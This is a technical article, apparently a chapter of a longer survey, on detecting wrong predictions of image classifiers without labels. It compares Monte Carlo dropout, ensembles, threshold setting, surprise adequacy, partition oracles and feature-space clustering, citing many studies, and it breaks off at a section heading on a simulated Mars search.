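| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

For the first image, each pass gives a fairly confident answer, but the answers conflict. This suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced with more training data. For the second image, every pass gives even odds. The image itself may not contain enough information to decide, and more training would not help with this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric. Predictive entropy is the same for both images, and only the mutual information (or the variance) differs.

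If the third image shows a dog, the model is wrong on every pass, but both measures make the prediction look safe. More passes wouldn't help, because there is no disagreement to find.

### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani gave the method a theoretical basis. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian inference instead assigns a probability to every possible set of weights w, given the training data D, and averages their predictions:

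$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The distribution p(w | D) is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replaced it with the distribution produced by dropping units at random. They showed that training with dropout before every weight layer makes this substitute as close as possible to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model. Under this interpretation, each pass uses weights sampled from an approximate posterior, and the spread of the predictions across passes shows how much uncertainty remains after training on the data.

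Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". Every network it samples has the same weights, with some set to zero. In one experiment, they fitted a curve made of ten components, so dropout could produce only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different curves. The true curve was not among them, so it had zero probability under the approximation. The approximation also had many separate peaks as an artefact of dropout, while the true posterior had only one.

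The zero probability is a smaller problem for a tester than it sounds, because 1,024 slightly wrong curves could still disagree where the model makes mistakes. Le Folgoc and colleagues also raise a more practical objection, which is that the dropout rate controls the spread and users choose this rate by hand, for example to maximise accuracy. At a rate of zero there is no spread, however little the model has learned. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the estimates as sensitive to the dropout rate and the architecture, and as often understating epistemic uncertainty.

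In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether the spread grows where data are missing. They sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle, and fitted them with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and a small network with dropout. The first two methods gave wider error bands inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. With dropout, the band stayed almost equally wide everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance stayed the same.

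These were toy problems, and the network in the one-dimensional case had two hidden layers of 32 units. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Gal and Ghahramani had trained networks with four or five layers of 1,024 units on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and there the uncertainty did grow far from the data. So uncertainty can grow where data are missing, but a tester can't assume that it will in a particular network.

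Many vision models also depart from the theory, which requires dropout before every weight layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, adds a single dropout layer just before the last layer of an image classifier and runs 20 passes. The earlier layers produce the same output on every pass, so the spread of the predictions can't reflect uncertainty about how the network represents the image.

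### Ensembles and what they cost

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on brain tumours, trains five networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then averages their probabilities. The formulas above still apply, with networks in place of passes. The two methods can also be combined by running dropout passes through every network in the ensemble.

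Networks that start from different weights tend to agree where they have data and diverge where they don't. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from different starting points, the error band widened in the gap in the data, much as it did with the Bayesian methods. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the 2017 paper that introduced deep ensembles found that they significantly outperformed dropout on images unlike the training data.

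Twenty dropout passes take about 20 times the computation of a single prediction. An ensemble of five takes five times the computation and also requires training and storing five networks. A table in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on a software library, puts dropout at 10 times the arithmetic of a single prediction and an ensemble at 4 times. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, in which case they take no longer than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that devices with limited resources may not be able to do this. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 passes, so there is little reason to run hundreds.

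An ensemble's extra computation may help little if the aim is only to find errors. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares an ensemble of five with MoDEX, a model designed to estimate its uncertainty in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 99.32 out of 100 for detecting misclassifications and MoDEX scored 99.18. Their accuracies were also almost equal, at 92.55% and 92.46%.

### Do wrong predictions get higher scores?

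A tester can use an uncertainty score that isn't properly Bayesian, as long as wrong predictions tend to score higher than right ones. By this standard, plain softmax confidence is hard to beat. FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark by Paul Jaeger and colleagues, compared methods of failure detection under several kinds of distribution shift and found softmax confidence the best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* similarly reports that careful evaluations have rarely found more elaborate scores to do better, and that no single score was consistently best in a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift.

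The ranking also depends on what testers want to detect. *U-SEG* (2026) compared uncertainty measures for segmentation and found no clear overall winner. Mutual information was clearly best at recognising images unlike the training data, but predictive entropy led in one of the two failure-detection tasks. Models can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones, so a score's success at detecting unfamiliar images is only indirect evidence that it can find errors.

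Dropout variance was little or no better than guessing at detecting wrong predictions in a study of ships in radar images, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026). The team froze six pretrained networks and trained a small classifier on top of each to tell cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats apart. They then used the variance over ten dropout passes to look for wrong predictions. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance level, was between 0.51 and 0.52 when training and test images came from the same dataset, and between 0.47 and 0.50 when they came from different ones.

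Awais and colleagues blame the placement of dropout, which was active only in the small classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence against dropout throughout a network, but it applies directly to the common practice of adding a classifier to a frozen pretrained model.

A model can also be less uncertain when it is wrong than when it is right. The clearest recent case is a cough detector that processes sound recordings as images of frequency over time. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested it on 12,161 recordings using 20 dropout passes. The average predictive entropy was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones (in natural-log units, where the maximum for two classes is 0.693). When the team kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%, which implies that about nine in ten of the errors were in that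 half.

Many of the false detections were speech, which the model confidently mistook for coughing on every pass, like the dog that scored 0.99 on four passes. A tester with labels could discover that uncertainty was lower for false detections than for correct ones and reverse the score, but a tester without labels would send the wrong half of the recordings for inspection.

A comparison on chest X-rays held the false-alarm rate roughly constant, which makes the detection rates easier to compare. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, worked with 207 pairs of an image and a finding, each with a box that a doctor had drawn around the finding. They simulated mistakes by attaching the wrong finding to about half of the boxes, and then compared three warning signals:

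| Signal | Wrong boxes caught | False alarms | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another finding matches the box better | 90.5% | 21.7% | 1 |
| Dropout, variance of the match scores | 51.0% | 25.1% | 30 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 23.4% | 22.7% | 30 |

Predictive entropy did no better than chance at flagging wrong boxes. It describes the prediction for the whole X-ray, so swapping the finding attached to a box doesn't affect it. The experiment shows that a check aimed at a particular kind of mistake can beat a general measure of uncertainty with a thirtieth as many passes. It didn't test how well dropout finds the classifier's own errors, because the simulated mistakes were in the doctors' boxes.

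Uncertainty still fails mainly on confident errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) argue that softmax confidence is bound to miss some of them, because an image's features can change in ways that hardly affect the confidence. Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of how typical the features are for the predicted class. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 combinations of model and shifted dataset. That count includes ties and doesn't measure the size of the gains, which were largest on natural shifts, such as photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles.

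### From uncertain pixels to a failed mask

A segmentation model produces an uncertainty score for every pixel, but a tester usually has to decide whether to inspect the whole image. The default is to average over all pixels, which can hide a small object completely. Take an image of 10,000 pixels in which a rock covers 100. If the variance is 0.2 on the rock and 0.001 everywhere else, the average is

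$$\frac{100 \times 0.2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.001}{10{,}000} = 0.00299$$

An image with a harmless variance of 0.003 at every pixel scores about the same, even though the passes disagree strongly about the rock.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of condensing an uncertainty map into one number, using ten datasets that include street scenes, crops, lung scans and microscope images. The plain average ranked lowest for detecting failed segmentations. The researchers mainly used dropout to estimate uncertainty, and got consistent results with softmax confidence, ensembles and transformed copies of the image.

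The alternatives also have problems. Averaging only the most uncertain 1% of pixels correctly gives the rock image a score of 0.2. But if the same rock appears in an image of 40,000 pixels, the top 1% also includes 300 background pixels, and the score drops to about 0.05. Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can lower the score when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.3, two pixels at 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 0.6. If the second pixel rises to 0.4, it is included and the average falls to 0.5.

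In Guarino and colleagues' comparison, the best method for detecting failures averages the uncertainty of the N most uncertain pixels, where N is the number of pixels the model assigned to objects. If the model assigned 100 pixels to a rock and the rest to background, the method would average the 100 most uncertain pixels, whatever the size of the image. No method was best on every dataset, and averaging over all pixels did reasonably well on the synthetic datasets, where confident failures were rare.

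Averaging uncertainty over each predicted object helps only if the model predicts the object. If it labels the whole rock as background, there is no rock region to average over. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) encountered this problem when testing whether uncertainty could reveal poorly segmented organs and other structures in medical scans. Structures that the model missed entirely received no score, so the study excluded them from the detection results and reported them separately as undetectable failures. An AUROC for segmentation may exclude such cases, even though they may be the most serious ones.

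Another option is to compare whole masks. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes scores that measure the overlap between masks from different passes or networks. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of the two regions, so the size of the background doesn't affect it. If two passes each mark 100 pixels as rock and share 50, the Dice score is 100/200, or 0.5.

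The masks can also come from transformed copies of the image, which makes the method similar to a flip test. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that these masks often disagree strongly at thin structures and boundaries, where errors are common in images of blood vessels, even when dropout shows only moderate uncertainty there. Dropout also tended to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain instead of pinpointing the errors.

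### Images without a single right answer

Some images would leave even a perfect judge unsure, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and a 5. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given everything the image shows. A model should be highly uncertain about such an image, so high uncertainty doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the model.

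Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images. From the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Weiss and colleagues took the 300 that the model was least sure about, as measured by predictive entropy. They picked out the 18 that looked most ambiguous and judged only a few of those clearly ambiguous. Most of the others were legible digits or images that showed no proper digit.

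To get more ambiguous images, they built a generator called AmbiGuess. It uses a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them, and it searches for codes that lie between two classes. Each image comes with a probability for both classes instead of a single label. Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 detectors on four kinds of difficult input. Besides ambiguous images, these were adversarial images (altered deliberately to fool a classifier), corrupted images, and invalid ones, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Each cell below gives the AUROC for digits and then for clothing:

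| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Ensemble of 20, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
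| Distance from training activations | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

The AUROC here measures how well a detector separates difficult images from ordinary ones, not wrong predictions from right ones. Softmax entropy is excellent at finding ambiguous images but mediocre at finding other difficult ones. Dropout hardly improves on it, despite the extra passes. The method in the last row, which compares the network's internal activations with those for its training images, shows the reverse pattern. Its scores of about 0.3 on ambiguous images mean that these usually looked more typical than ordinary images.

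In theory, mutual information should ignore ambiguity, since it removes the uncertainty that all passes share. An ideal version would score about 0.5 in the first column. The ensemble comes close for clothing, at 0.57, but scores 0.84 for digits. High mutual information therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks training data, because the image may be ambiguous.

Weiss and colleagues recommend giving ambiguous images high priority when looking for likely misclassifications, but low priority or none when choosing images for retraining, because more data can't remove the ambiguity. If a tester ranks images by entropy, human labellers are likely to disagree about some of the highest-ranked ones.

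### Setting a threshold, and why it drifts

A tester needs an uncertainty cut-off to accept or reject individual predictions, and choosing one requires labelled images. The simplest way is to compute the uncertainty for a few hundred of these images and pick the cut-off that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate. If missed errors are the main concern, the tester can instead pick the cut-off that accepts the most predictions while keeping the error rate among accepted predictions below a target.

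A low error rate on a small sample may be luck, so the second method needs a safety margin. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images and accepts a rule only if a statistical upper bound on its error rate is below 5% or 10%. Because it tries 315 rules, it also corrects for the chance that one of them looks good by accident. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, a single rule fixed in advance must accept 59 images without an error, while the best of 315 rules must accept 171.

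Such a guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the labelled ones. *ShiftGuard* does not test under distribution shift. A shift can make a threshold unreliable even if the score still ranks errors equally well. Suppose the scores of correct predictions are normally distributed with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A cut-off of 0.33 then flags about 10% of them. If snow raises every score by 0.10, the same cut-off flags 38%. The AUROC stays the same because the scores of correct and incorrect predictions rise by the same amount.

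The error rate among accepted predictions can also rise even if the surrogate doesn't change. In the earlier example with 1,000 images and 50 errors, 1.2% of the accepted predictions were wrong. If snow raises the number of errors to 200 while the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, 40 of 760 accepted predictions are wrong, or 5.3%. If the scores don't respond to unfamiliar data, as in Djupskås and colleagues' experiments, the tester gets no warning.

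Thresholds can fail even without an obvious shift. Solkhan and colleagues split one collection of recordings in half and tuned a cut-off on the first half, using distance in feature space rather than dropout uncertainty. When they applied it to the second half, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 82% to 34%. In the X-ray study, raising the cut-off for the dropout variance from 0.0001 to 0.0005 reduced the false-alarm rate from 25.1% to 0.5%, so a tiny change in the scores could drastically change how often the alarm is triggered. For another of their variance scores, Khanbayov and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off again for every newly trained version of the network.

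## What can the grouping of images in feature space reveal?

Uncertainty scores summarise a network's output. The feature vector one step before the output holds more detail, and a tester can use it to find other images with similar feature vectors. All the checks described here assume that images with the same correct answer lie close together in feature space. If a classifier labels an image "cat" but the image lies among training photographs of dogs, the prediction is suspect.

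Training makes this assumption partly true. The last layer of a typical classifier only computes weighted sums of the features, so the earlier layers must map images of one class to a region where the same weights give the right answer. The assumption is less reliable for images unlike the training data. It can also fail on the misclassified images a tester wants to find, because an image of a dog that the network mistakes for a cat often has features similar to those of cat images.

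People use feature space in two ways that they often confuse. The first is to judge a single prediction by comparing the image with nearby training images, which provides a surrogate oracle. The second is to sort suspect images into groups, so that people can inspect a few from each group instead of all of them. This sorting does not determine whether any prediction is correct, so people still have to judge the images they inspect.

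### Nearest neighbours and class centres

The simplest way to judge a prediction is a vote. The tester finds, say, the ten training images closest to the test image and looks at their labels. If eight are labelled "dog" and the model predicts "cat", the tester flags the prediction. The training images need labels, which they normally have, but the test image doesn't.

This vote is less independent of the model than it looks. Suppose the features come from the layer just before the output. For feature vector h, the last layer computes $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and offset for class i. For two images with vectors h and h′,

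$$|z_i - z_i'| \le \|w_i\| \, \|h - h'\|$$

so very close neighbours get nearly the same scores and usually the same predicted class. Their labels can contradict the prediction only if the model also got those training images wrong, or if a boundary between classes runs through the neighbourhood.

Testers can also ignore the labels of the neighbours and use the distance itself. An image far from all training images is unfamiliar, and its prediction deserves less trust. A cheaper version computes the average feature vector of each class, μ, and measures the distance to the nearest of these centres. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the features spread:

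$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes that spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image 4 units from the centre along the first feature has a distance of 4, but an image 4 units away along the second has a distance of only 1. The centre can be misleading when a class has two separate clumps, such as birds in flight and birds on branches, because the average then lies between them, where there may be no images of birds.

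### Distance-based surprise adequacy

A distance of 3 may be large in a crowded part of feature space and small in an empty one. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed a score that adjusts for this. They record the activations of a network's units for each image and call the resulting list an activation trace. For a test image x, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) then takes three steps:

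1. Among the training images that the model assigns to the class it predicts for x, find the one closest to x. Call it $x_a$.
2. Among the training images that the model assigns to any other class, find the one closest to $x_a$. Call it $x_b$.
3. Divide the distance from x to $x_a$ by the distance from $x_a$ to $x_b$.

If the model predicts "cat" for an image, and the nearest training cat is 3 units away, DSA depends on how close that training cat is to its nearest non-cat. If that distance is 6 units, DSA is 3/6 = 0.5. If the training cat had a dog only 2 units away, DSA would be 3/2 = 1.5, which makes the prediction more suspicious.

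The distance in the denominator starts from the training cat, so the score does not depend on the test image's direction from that cat. An image halfway between the cat and the dog scores 0.5, and so does an image 3 units from the cat on the side away from the dog, which puts it 9 units from the dog. A dog that the network places 0.6 units from the training cat scores 0.1 and looks very safe.

Kim and colleagues group the reference images by predicted class, so the model's errors also affect these groups. If the model classifies a training image of a dog as a cat, that image joins the cat group, and similar new images of dogs then look unsurprising. Grouping by true label would fix this, but misclassified images would still tend to fall in the wrong region of feature space.

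DSA needs class boundaries, so Kim and colleagues don't use it for steering angles. Their alternative, likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), estimates how densely training images fill the region around x and takes the negative logarithm of that density. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6 and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For classifiers, they compute the density only from images of the predicted class, since an image classified as a cat can be ordinary among all the training images but unusual among the cats.

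A high score can also mean that the image is irrelevant. Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier, which would be very surprising but of little use as a test.

How well the score works depends on choices that have nothing to do with the test images. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point to a case in the original experiments where the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99 and another layer of the same network gave 0.82. They then trained one network for handwritten digits 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. Here is the average AUROC, with the range over the 100 networks for LSA, which varied more:

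| Altered images | DSA | LSA | LSA, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Corrupted, for example in contrast | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76–0.80 |

As in the earlier comparison of 16 detectors, these numbers measure how well a score separates altered images from ordinary ones, rather than wrong predictions from correct ones.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Comparing 10,000 test digits with 60,000 training digits can mean calculating up to 600 million distances, and Weiss and colleagues improved the code to cut the time on a laptop from almost five minutes to 13 seconds. Using a random third of the training data lowered DSA's AUROC on adversarial images by less than 1%. They also tried keeping only the least surprising training images, hoping to remove stray points that make odd inputs look normal, but this did no better than random sampling.

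### Generated images in place of training data

Surprise adequacy requires the training data, which a tester who bought or downloaded the model may not have. In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo (2025) replace the training images with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prompt it with "A real image of" followed by the class name, run the pictures through the model under test, and compute LSA against the resulting activations.

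Scoring test images with the substitute put them in much the same order as scoring them with the real training data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means identical order, averaged 0.88 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.85 over 15 ImageNet classes. The lowest value was 0.71, for frogs. But the raw scores often covered different ranges, so a cut-off chosen with the real training data would not work with the substitute.

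A prompt may not match the dataset's definition of a class. CIFAR-10's truck class, for example, includes only large trucks and excludes pickups, but an image generator given the prompt "a truck" may well produce a pickup. Changing the prompt to "a big truck" raised the correlation for that class from 0.78 to 0.82. A tester who has no training data may also not know how its creators defined the classes, and so can't notice the mismatch.

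Kim and Yoo found that the tested models recognised the generated pictures more often than real test images. For food, accuracy was 92% on generated pictures and 79% on real ones. The researchers take this as support for the method, but it also suggests that the generated pictures are more typical than real photographs. An unusual burrito could then look surprising compared with the generated ones, even if it resembles several burritos in the real training set.

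A high correlation means that DANDI reproduces LSA's ranking, including any errors in it. Kim and Yoo also measured accuracy directly and found that it rose as surprise fell, with either set of reference images. They then damaged copies of each network by adding noise to the weights, and checked whether the most surprising images revealed the damage. With 30 images per class on ImageNet, DANDI's selection revealed it for 12 of 15 classes and the original method's for 11. The undamaged network had classified every image in this test correctly, so the test shows that surprising images are sensitive to damage, but not how many of the original network's mistakes they would reveal.

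### Partition oracles

A partition oracle first decides which broad group an image belongs to and then checks whether the predicted class belongs to that group. Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, a doctoral thesis, builds one called PAOC. It works as follows:

1. Cluster the training images without using their labels.
2. Assign each class to the cluster that contains most of its images. If 600 sevens fall in cluster A and 400 in cluster B, all sevens go to A.
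3. Train one new network to predict an image's group, and another network for each group to tell apart the classes within it.
4. For a new image, flag the prediction if its class is outside the predicted group. Otherwise ask that group's network for a class, and flag the prediction if the two answers differ.

For handwritten digits, the groups were {4, 7, 9}, {3, 5, 8} and {0, 1, 2, 6}. Clustering puts similar classes together, so the group check alone misses the most likely confusions. If the model misreads a 4 as a 9, the prediction stays within the same group, and only the specialised network can catch the error. PAOC therefore relies heavily on additional classifiers, which are trained on the same images as the model under test and may share its mistakes.

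Guerriero tested PAOC on nine networks, three for each of three datasets, and compared it with SelfChecker, an older tool. SelfChecker estimates how densely training images fill the feature space of each layer, uses labelled validation images to choose the most useful layers, and raises an alarm when the densities there don't fit the prediction. The ranges in the table are over the three networks for each dataset:

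| Images | PAOC, errors caught | PAOC, false alarms | SelfChecker, errors caught | SelfChecker, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 58–75% | 2–3% | 72–84% | 1–10% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 73–78% | 13–15% | 79–83% | 25–35% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 74–79% | 26–30% | 87–89% | 19–31% |

Unlike the experiments on altered images, this comparison counts wrong predictions, and both tools catch most of them. On the harder datasets, however, PAOC also flags up to 30% of correct predictions. The tool that catches more errors can also waste more of a tester's time. On one digit network, SelfChecker caught 84% of the errors and PAOC caught 62%, but the F1 scores in the thesis imply that only about 20% of SelfChecker's alarms were actual errors, compared with about 41% of PAOC's.

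PAOC caught the smallest share of digit errors, 58%, on the network whose design Guerriero had reused for PAOC's own classifiers. Similar networks may make similar mistakes, which would explain the low share. But that network's errors may be harder to catch, since SelfChecker also did worst on it.

### Grouping mistakes to count faults

A model that misreads 500 nearly identical pictures of white cats has arguably one fault, while a model that fails on 50 unrelated pictures may have many. Counting wrong predictions hides this difference. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore group wrong predictions and count each group as one fault:

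1. Run the model on labelled images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Pass these through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and record 512 features for each. Rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add two more entries for each image, its correct class and the class the model predicted.
4. Reduce the 514 numbers to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are so sparse that clustering works poorly.
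5. Run HDBSCAN, which treats dense regions as groups and leaves isolated points out as noise. The groups can have any shape.

The pipeline grouped only images that the researchers knew the model had misclassified, and it took the correct label as an input. It therefore organises known errors but does not find new ones. A tester without labels could run the remaining steps on images flagged by a surrogate oracle, but the groups would then mix real errors with false alarms, and the method's results on known errors would no longer apply.

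Grouping known errors can greatly reduce the number of images to inspect. One digit network made 9,270 errors on its training and test images combined, and these fell into 85 groups. Inspecting three images from each group would mean looking at 255 images. A CIFAR-10 network made 2,880 errors, but these formed 187 groups, so the same rule would require inspecting 561 images.

To test whether the images in a group were misclassified for the same reason, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest groups for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. They added 85% of one group to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%, repeating this five times per group. If the images shared a cause, training on most of them should correct the network's errors on the rest. The original networks had misclassified all of these images, so accuracy started at zero. After retraining,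 average accuracy on the held-back images was 67% for one network and 69% for the other, compared with only 28% and 30% on images from the other groups.

This is good evidence that the groups capture something the model can learn, but weaker evidence that each group is a separate fault. Images in a group look alike and the model confuses them in similar ways, so learning some of them would help with the others whatever the original cause. For the first network, accuracy on the other groups was between 27% and 29% whichever group the researchers added. They attribute the improvement to related faults being fixed together, but because the figure varies so little, it might mostly be an effect of retraining itself, since a retrained network will get some old errors right by chance.

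The researchers used these fault counts to test ways of choosing a varied test set without labels. Their best measure, geometric diversity, is the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span:

$$G = \det(V V^{T})$$

where each row of V holds one image's features. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles give G = 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions and give 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Over four combinations of model and dataset, sets with higher diversity contained somewhat more distinct faults, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.39.

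Aghababaeyan and colleagues also ran a check that matters more to a tester who has only unlabelled images. They clustered two whole test sets, correct and wrong predictions together, and drew random samples of 100 to 400 images. Samples that covered more of these clusters did not cover more fault groups. The rank correlations between the two kinds of coverage ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was both positive and statistically significant. This experiment therefore gives no support for choosing images to label by taking a few from every cluster.

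### Clustering transformations instead of images

Gudaparthi, Naidu and Niu (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing of Image Classification and Consistency Analysis Using Clustering*, clustered image operations rather than images. They applied common operations to a test set, measured how each one changed the accuracy and loss of three networks, and clustered the operations by these effects. They then compared the clusters with their own manual classification. Affine operations, such as rotation and shifting, behaved consistently, as did those that add noise.

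Testers could use such groups to avoid running several transformations that have the same effect. However, measuring accuracy requires labels, and the clusters contain transformations rather than images, so the study gives no evidence on whether an image's position in feature space reveals a wrong prediction.

### Why a tidy cluster can be wrong

Clustering always needs some measure of quality, and a common one that requires no labels is the silhouette score. For one image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its group and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other group. Then

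$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With a = 2 and b = 5, s is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means the image lies well inside its group, a score near 0 means it lies on the border, and a negative score means it would fit better in another group. The clustering's score is the average over all images. The fault groups of Aghababaeyan and colleagues scored between 0.64 and 0.75.

The silhouette score is calculated without the correct labels, so compact, well-separated groups can reflect an irrelevant feature. Guerriero illustrates this with pictures of a dolphin, an airplane, a dog and a country house. A person might separate the animals from the objects, but an algorithm that groups by background colour would put the dolphin with the airplane, because both are surrounded by blue, and the dog with the house, because both are surrounded by green. These groups could still have an excellent silhouette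 score. In the experiment on CIFAR-10, PAOC's clustering put frogs with airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and all the other animals together. PAOC can still use the first group if its classifiers recognise it reliably, but interpreting that group as "vehicles" would misclassify the frogs.

Tian and colleagues propose a test of whether a model relies on irrelevant parts of the image. Damaging the background should leave the predicted label unchanged, while damaging the object should change the label or lower the confidence. The test needs no class labels, but someone has to mark which pixels belong to the object.

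Taking features from a separate network such as VGG-16 keeps the tested model's errors from directly affecting how images are grouped, but the grouping will miss differences that the separate network doesn't capture. VGG-16 was trained on everyday photographs, so it might produce nearly identical features for two rock textures that matter to a planetary lander.

The number of groups also depends on settings the tester must choose: how many neighbours UMAP considers, how tightly it may pack points and how small an HDBSCAN group may be. If the minimum size is 20, a fault with 12 examples can be labelled as noise or merged with another group. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several configurations and kept the one with the best scores, after also looking at the features within the groups. This is reasonable, but the good silhouette scores partly result from the search. If the tester computes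 the score after UMAP, tighter packing alone can raise it.

HDBSCAN labelled between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images as noise, meaning that they belonged to no group, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed them from their later experiments. Removing them makes sense for counting common faults, but in a safety test, a strange one-off failure may be the image most worth inspecting.

### Classes absent from training

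If a classifier can only output "cat" or "dog", every prediction it makes for a horse is wrong. Distance in feature space should help detect these errors, provided the network places the horse away from both classes. It may not do so, since its training never required it to learn features that distinguish horses.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* tests this on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers and household items. Nearest-neighbour distance separated the new classes from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.85, barely better than the 0.83 of plain softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance to the class centres scored only 0.57, close to guessing. An improved version reached 0.91. It rescales the feature vectors to equal length, adds features from an earlier layer, and feeds the distance, the similarity to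 class centres and the entropy into a small network trained with examples of unfamiliar images. The choice of distance measure can therefore matter more than the decision to use distance at all.

Tightening the groups in feature space can make unfamiliar images harder to spot. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The paper's measure of compactness rose from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images (house numbers, the new CIFAR-100 classes and random noise) fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The paper suggests that tightening the groups reduced the space between them, where unfamiliar images would otherwise stand out, or distorted the spread that Mahalanobis distance relies on.

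The drop is small and comes from a single training run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss gave averages between 0.921 and 0.945, so chance can change the result by more than the reported drop. Still, the single run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five. The experiment gives no reason to think that tighter clusters make it easier to find inputs that are unfamiliar to a model.

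## Which signal finds the most real failures on the same system?

Separate studies of these signals are hard to compare because each uses its own model, images and definition of an error. It is fairer to run several signals on one system and check them against the ground truth, but the few studies that do this disagree. Mirroring worked best on a network that maps Martian terrain, and an ensemble worked best on a simulated car. Monte Carlo dropout was barely better than chance on the Martian terrain network, but nearly as good as the ensemble on some of the car's faults.

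The Mars study is Attaoui and Pastore's 2025 paper, whose review of simulators found that they often lack the ground truth testers need. The paper presents ORBIT, which searches a simulator for images on which a network fails. Any of four signals can guide the search: disagreement between the predictions for an image and its mirror image, disagreement after adding noise, surprise adequacy, or variance across dropout passes.

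### Searching a simulated Mars

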